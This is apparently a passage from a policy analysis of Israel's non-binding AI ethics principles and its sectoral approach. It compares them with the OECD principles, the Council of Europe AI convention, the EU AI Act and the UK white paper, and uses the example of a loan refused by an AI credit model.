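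In 2025 the Authority published draft guidance on AI. The draft shows how the Authority interprets the law, but it carries less weight than a final guideline, so a company should check whether the Authority has since adopted or changed it.

The finance task force proposed one change to that law, adding legal grounds besides consent for using personal information to develop and train AI systems, with safeguards for the people concerned. Barnea Jaffa Lande pointed out that this may need legislation. A bank that treated the proposal as permission could break the law.

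### The Center, the forums and the risk tool

The AI Policy relies on shared institutions to keep sectoral regulators consistent. The Coordination Center was to advise regulators, publish practical tools, update the policy and monitor how the government carried it out. A senior official from the Ministry of Innovation would chair its steering committee, with members from bodies including the Ministry of Justice and the Privacy Protection Authority. The ministry also proposed a forum where regulators could discuss common problems and another for industry, academia and civil society.

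The risk management tool was meant to give regulators and companies a common way to assess AI systems. In 2022 the minister told her director general to set up an inter-ministerial team to develop it. The 2023 policy gave the job to the Coordination Center, so any delay in setting up the Center would also delay the tool.

There is little public evidence that these arrangements work as planned. The finance task force's preface traces the government's work on AI through Resolutions 212 and 173, the AI Policy and an academic study, but doesn't mention the Center. The task force also proposed its own definition of AI and its own scale of two risk levels, and left most of the classification to institutions. A working common tool would have made some of this unnecessary. The task force did thank one official for his help, Yosef Gedalyahu, who had helped coordinate the 2022 draft at the Ministry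 of Justice and was by then at the Ministry of Innovation. His help does not show that the forums meet or that other regulators have anyone to consult.

It would make sense for the National AI Directorate to do this work, but there is no clear sign that the government has transferred it there. The June 2026 program does not settle whether this has happened, and its listed provisions do not adopt the AI Policy.

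### The dispute over soft, sectoral regulation

The ministry favored sectoral regulation on the grounds that AI has too many uses for one detailed law to cover. A general statute would still need separate rules for hospitals, banks and cars, and might be out of date by the time the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed it. The ministry still recommended periodically reviewing whether such a law is needed.

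The Israel Democracy Institute criticized the regulatory approach in its opinion on the 2022 draft. The annex itself contains a strong argument against separate rules for each field, which is that many AI problems are the same in every field and separate rules can produce gaps, contradictions and uncertainty. The ministry's answer was coordination, so the Center's uncertain state weakens the whole approach.

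Funding is part of the problem. The AI Policy says the Center should have sufficient funds, but its English summary doesn't give an amount. The ministry acknowledged in the annex that regulators need considerable resources to understand AI and do not always have them. Even the financial regulators, who are better placed than most, asked for government money beyond their ordinary budgets to develop AI tools for supervision.

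Experience in finance supports arguments for both sectoral regulation and a general law. The task force's recommendations are far more specific than the ethical principles, and a general law might not have covered investment advice or insurance in such detail. But the final report took 33 months and is still not binding, which weakens the argument that sectoral regulation is faster than legislation. The task force was also confident that it could manage the risks because finance is already closely supervised, whereas an employer that uses AI to sort job applications may have no comparable supervisor.

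## How the principles compare with international frameworks

Israel has commercial reasons to keep its AI rules close to those of other countries, since its small market depends on foreign products and its own companies export. In the annex to the 2022 draft, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology gave another reason, which is that rules that fall behind those abroad may fail to protect people's rights.

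Israeli regulation was already generally moving in this direction. Under a 2021 statute on the principles of regulation, new rules should normally draw on those of international organizations or of developed countries with significant markets. A reform that year brought Israeli import rules closer to foreign ones to increase competition and lower prices.

The ministry used "compatibility" to mean that the content of Israeli rules should match what global markets accept, as far as possible, even where the legal arrangements and their implementation differ. Two frameworks can therefore be compatible in this sense even if only one gives people enforceable rights.

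### The OECD's five principles and Israel's six

The table compares the English summary of the AI Policy with the current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organization revised in 2023 and 2024.

| OECD principle | Israeli principle | Main differences in the Israeli wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation | Adds national leadership; omits inclusion and the reduction of inequalities |
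| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Human-centric AI; equality and non-discrimination | Splits the principle in two; omits democratic values and human oversight |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Adds notice of AI-based decisions; omits information for challenging them |
| Robustness, security and safety | Reliability, robustness, security and safety | Asks for suitable measures, without the OECD's standard for the result |
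| Accountability | Accountability | Close to the OECD's, but without traceability |

The OECD's growth principle covers benefits "for people and the planet", such as the inclusion of underrepresented groups and the protection of the environment, which every member could support. Israel's policy keeps growth, sustainable development and well-being, and adds Israeli leadership in the industry, a national goal that other countries have no reason to promote.

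The second OECD principle is so broad that Israel's policy divides it in two. One principle, human-centric AI, covers the rule of law, dignity and privacy, and the other covers equality and non-discrimination. The split makes equality harder to overlook. The name "human-centric" comes from the OECD's 2019 heading, "human-centred values and fairness", which the organization replaced in 2024.

The OECD principle includes democratic values, labor rights and social justice, which appear in neither Israeli principle. The ministry did mention Israel's democratic system in the annex, as one of the starting points of human-centric AI, so leaving out democratic values was probably not a rejection of them. Israel also added "public interests", a phrase the OECD does not use in this principle. The phrase is broad enough that a company or an official could cite it for or against an individual's claim.

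In 2019 the OECD asked those who develop and operate AI to have safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", wording it has since changed to "human agency and oversight". The OECD offers this as an example of a safeguard and ties it to the context, so it does not require a person to take part in every decision. Someone who wants human review can still cite the OECD's wording, but the six Israeli principles contain no such phrase.

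Under the OECD's transparency principle, people adversely affected by an AI system should receive information that enables them to challenge its output. The 2019 version already mentioned such a challenge. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology kept the explanation in its own transparency principle but left out the purpose of enabling a challenge, which is the omission that matters most to people harmed by a decision. A company could therefore explain a refusal clearly and still have no process for reconsidering it. The OECD's text is not a full remedy either, because it does not specify who should hear the challenge or what should happen if it succeeds.

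The Israeli policy is more explicit than the OECD principles about who should be told that AI is in use. Both cover people who interact with an AI system, and the Israeli principle also covers people who never interact with the system but are the subject of its recommendation or decision.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD adopted its latest revision on 3 May 2024, less than five months after the AI Policy came out. According to the OECD, the changes included:

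- addressing misinformation and disinformation, and protecting the integrity of information
- dealing with misuse and with uses outside a system's intended purpose
- clarifying what information people should receive, including a system's capabilities and limitations
- making sure that people can safely override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm
- working with suppliers and users to address risks
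- referring explicitly to environmental sustainability

The OECD also moved risk management and traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions so others can examine them later) to the accountability principle. Israel had already put risk management under accountability in 2023, and the 2022 annex recommended documentation under the safety principle. On the other points, the gap between the Israeli and OECD principles has mostly widened. The English text of Israel's six principles does not cover shutting down a dangerous system or the integrity of information.

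There is no public sign that Israel has updated its principles to match the OECD's 2024 revision. However, the revised recommendation is addressed to OECD members, including Israel. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments to do their best to implement them. An Israeli regulator can therefore use the 2024 text to fill gaps in the 2023 AI Policy, as long as it does not present the additions as part of that policy.

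### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. Israel followed the negotiations as an observer and signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, but had not ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

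The convention was not yet in force by then. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that it needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Israel's signature shows that it supports the treaty but does not oblige it to carry out the terms.

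If Israel ratified the convention and it entered into force, the public sector, which the AI Policy leaves out, would see the greatest change. Israel would have to apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it would have to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It could either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take other appropriate measures, and it would have to declare which option it had chosen.

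Among the other signatories, Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. The database lists no declaration from Israel, which could still make one when it ratifies.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) leaves Israel some room to cite the AI Policy as a way of meeting the duty to address private-sector risks. The duty is binding, but a state may fulfil it with existing law, administrative steps or voluntary measures. Israel could cite its privacy, consumer and discrimination laws along with the ethical principles. But the report also makes clear that addressing a risk takes more than acknowledging it, so the six principles, which are not binding, would be weak evidence on their own.

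The convention also deals with remedies, in Articles 14 and 15. In the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the version its ministers' deputies sent to the organization's parliamentary assembly that March, states had to make sure that people affected by a system with a significant effect on human rights:

- could get enough information to contest a decision based substantially on it
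- had an effective way to complain to a competent authority

These duties applied only as far as a state's international obligations already required remedies, and had to be consistent with its legal system. The draft also required states to set up an oversight mechanism, report on their progress within two years and assess whether to ban some uses of AI. The six Israeli principles contain no counterpart to any of these duties.

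### The EU AI Act

The European Union chose a single law for AI in every field, an approach Israel decided against. In the 2022 annex, the Israeli ministry described the draft of that law as the most detailed legislative model of its kind. The EU adopted the law, called the AI Act, in June 2024. It bans some uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for others and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

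The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants about its use and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

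The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and under its original timetable the duties for credit scoring would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

The Act also applies to Israeli companies. A Tel Aviv developer that sells a credit-scoring system in the EU must meet the Act's requirements for developers, even if it already follows the Israeli principles. An Israeli bank that uses the same system only for customers in Israel is not covered.

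### The UK's principles

The United Kingdom is the closest model for what Israel is trying to do. In the 2022 annex, the ministry noted that the British government had clearly preferred sectoral regulation, with common principles that each regulator would apply using its own expertise. The British government set out the current five in its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023):

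- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The UK still has no general AI statute, and its principles have no statutory force. Regulators apply them through their existing powers, as Israeli regulators are meant to do.

The main difference in content is the fifth British principle, under which people should, where appropriate, be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. The annex quotes what the British government's 2022 proposals said about fairness, and those proposals also included a principle on routes to redress, so the idea was available to Israel when it wrote its own principles. The ministry did not explain why it adopted no equivalent.

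The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because the white paper created no new rights or routes to redress. The British government asked regulators to make existing routes clearer, which helps only where such routes exist. But its stated principles do cover how people can appeal, while an Israeli regulator could follow all six of Israel's principles without considering the subject.

### A refused loan under each framework

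Suppose a private lender refuses someone a personal loan because an AI system has rated them a poor risk, and an employee signs the refusal without checking it.

| Framework | Force in late 2026 | What the applicant should learn | How the applicant can challenge the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli principles | Non-binding | That the lender used AI and, where appropriate, why it refused | No route in the principles |
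| OECD principles | Political commitment | The factors or logic behind the result, where feasible and useful | Information for a challenge, but no procedure |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force; Israel has signed only | Depends on the measures Israel chooses | Depends on the measures Israel chooses |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with credit-scoring duties subject to the timetable above | That the lender uses the system, what part it played and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to the supervising authority |
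| UK principles | No statutory force | Appropriate information about the use of AI and the decision | A principle of redress that relies on existing law |

In Israel, a loan applicant can cite the transparency principle to the lender, but any enforceable claim has to be based on law, such as the rules on credit data, discrimination or privacy.

Ratifying the convention might not change this. The Council of Europe cites creditworthiness decisions as a use of AI that can affect human rights, but Israel would choose how to deal with private lenders. Israeli courts also generally do not enforce a treaty as domestic law until the Knesset passes a law giving it effect. The applicant would have a stronger case if the lender were distributing state loans on the government's behalf, because the convention would then apply in full.

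An applicant in the EU is better off. Once the high-risk duties apply, someone significantly affected by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the lender if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not entitle them to a new decision, but EU data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human review them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The applicant might therefore have these rights even if an employee signed off on the lender's decision.

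In the UK, the lender's regulator should consider explanation and redress when it applies the principles, but the applicant's rights again come from outside them. UK data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and customers of regulated lenders can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free.

### Compatible wording and unequal rights

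Shared wording arguably makes rules easier to follow across borders. For example, a developer that tests its credit model for bias and records the results can show the same file to an Israeli bank and a European one. According to the OECD, its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, called its principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking" when it updated them in 2024. The convention's drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD to harmonize terminology.

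A foreign developer that complies with the EU AI Act will already have done most of what is needed to follow the Israeli principles, and nothing in the six principles obviously conflicts with the Act. The policy therefore helps to keep the Israeli market open to foreign products. Sectoral rules could still undo this, because foreign suppliers would have to check each difference, such as the finance task force's separate definition of AI.

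The principles are of limited help to Israeli companies that export to the EU. A company that has followed them at home will know the vocabulary of the EU AI Act and may have useful records. But following the principles has no legal recognition under the Act, so the company must still meet every duty in it before selling a high-risk system in the EU.

Israel's principles and the EU AI Act use similar wording but give different protection to a person who is refused a loan. In Israel, "transparency" means an explanation that a lender should consider giving, while under the EU AI Act it includes one that an applicant can demand. The ministry sought compatible content but accepted different legal arrangements, and it never promised equal rights. Companies and officials would therefore be wrong to cite the principles' OECD origins as proof that Israelis have the same protection as Europeans.

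Adding a sentence on challenging decisions would take little effort and would bring the Israeli text closer to the OECD's and the UK's. It would also prompt regulators to ask whether people in their field have anywhere to appeal, though it would not by itself give the borrower a right to an answer.
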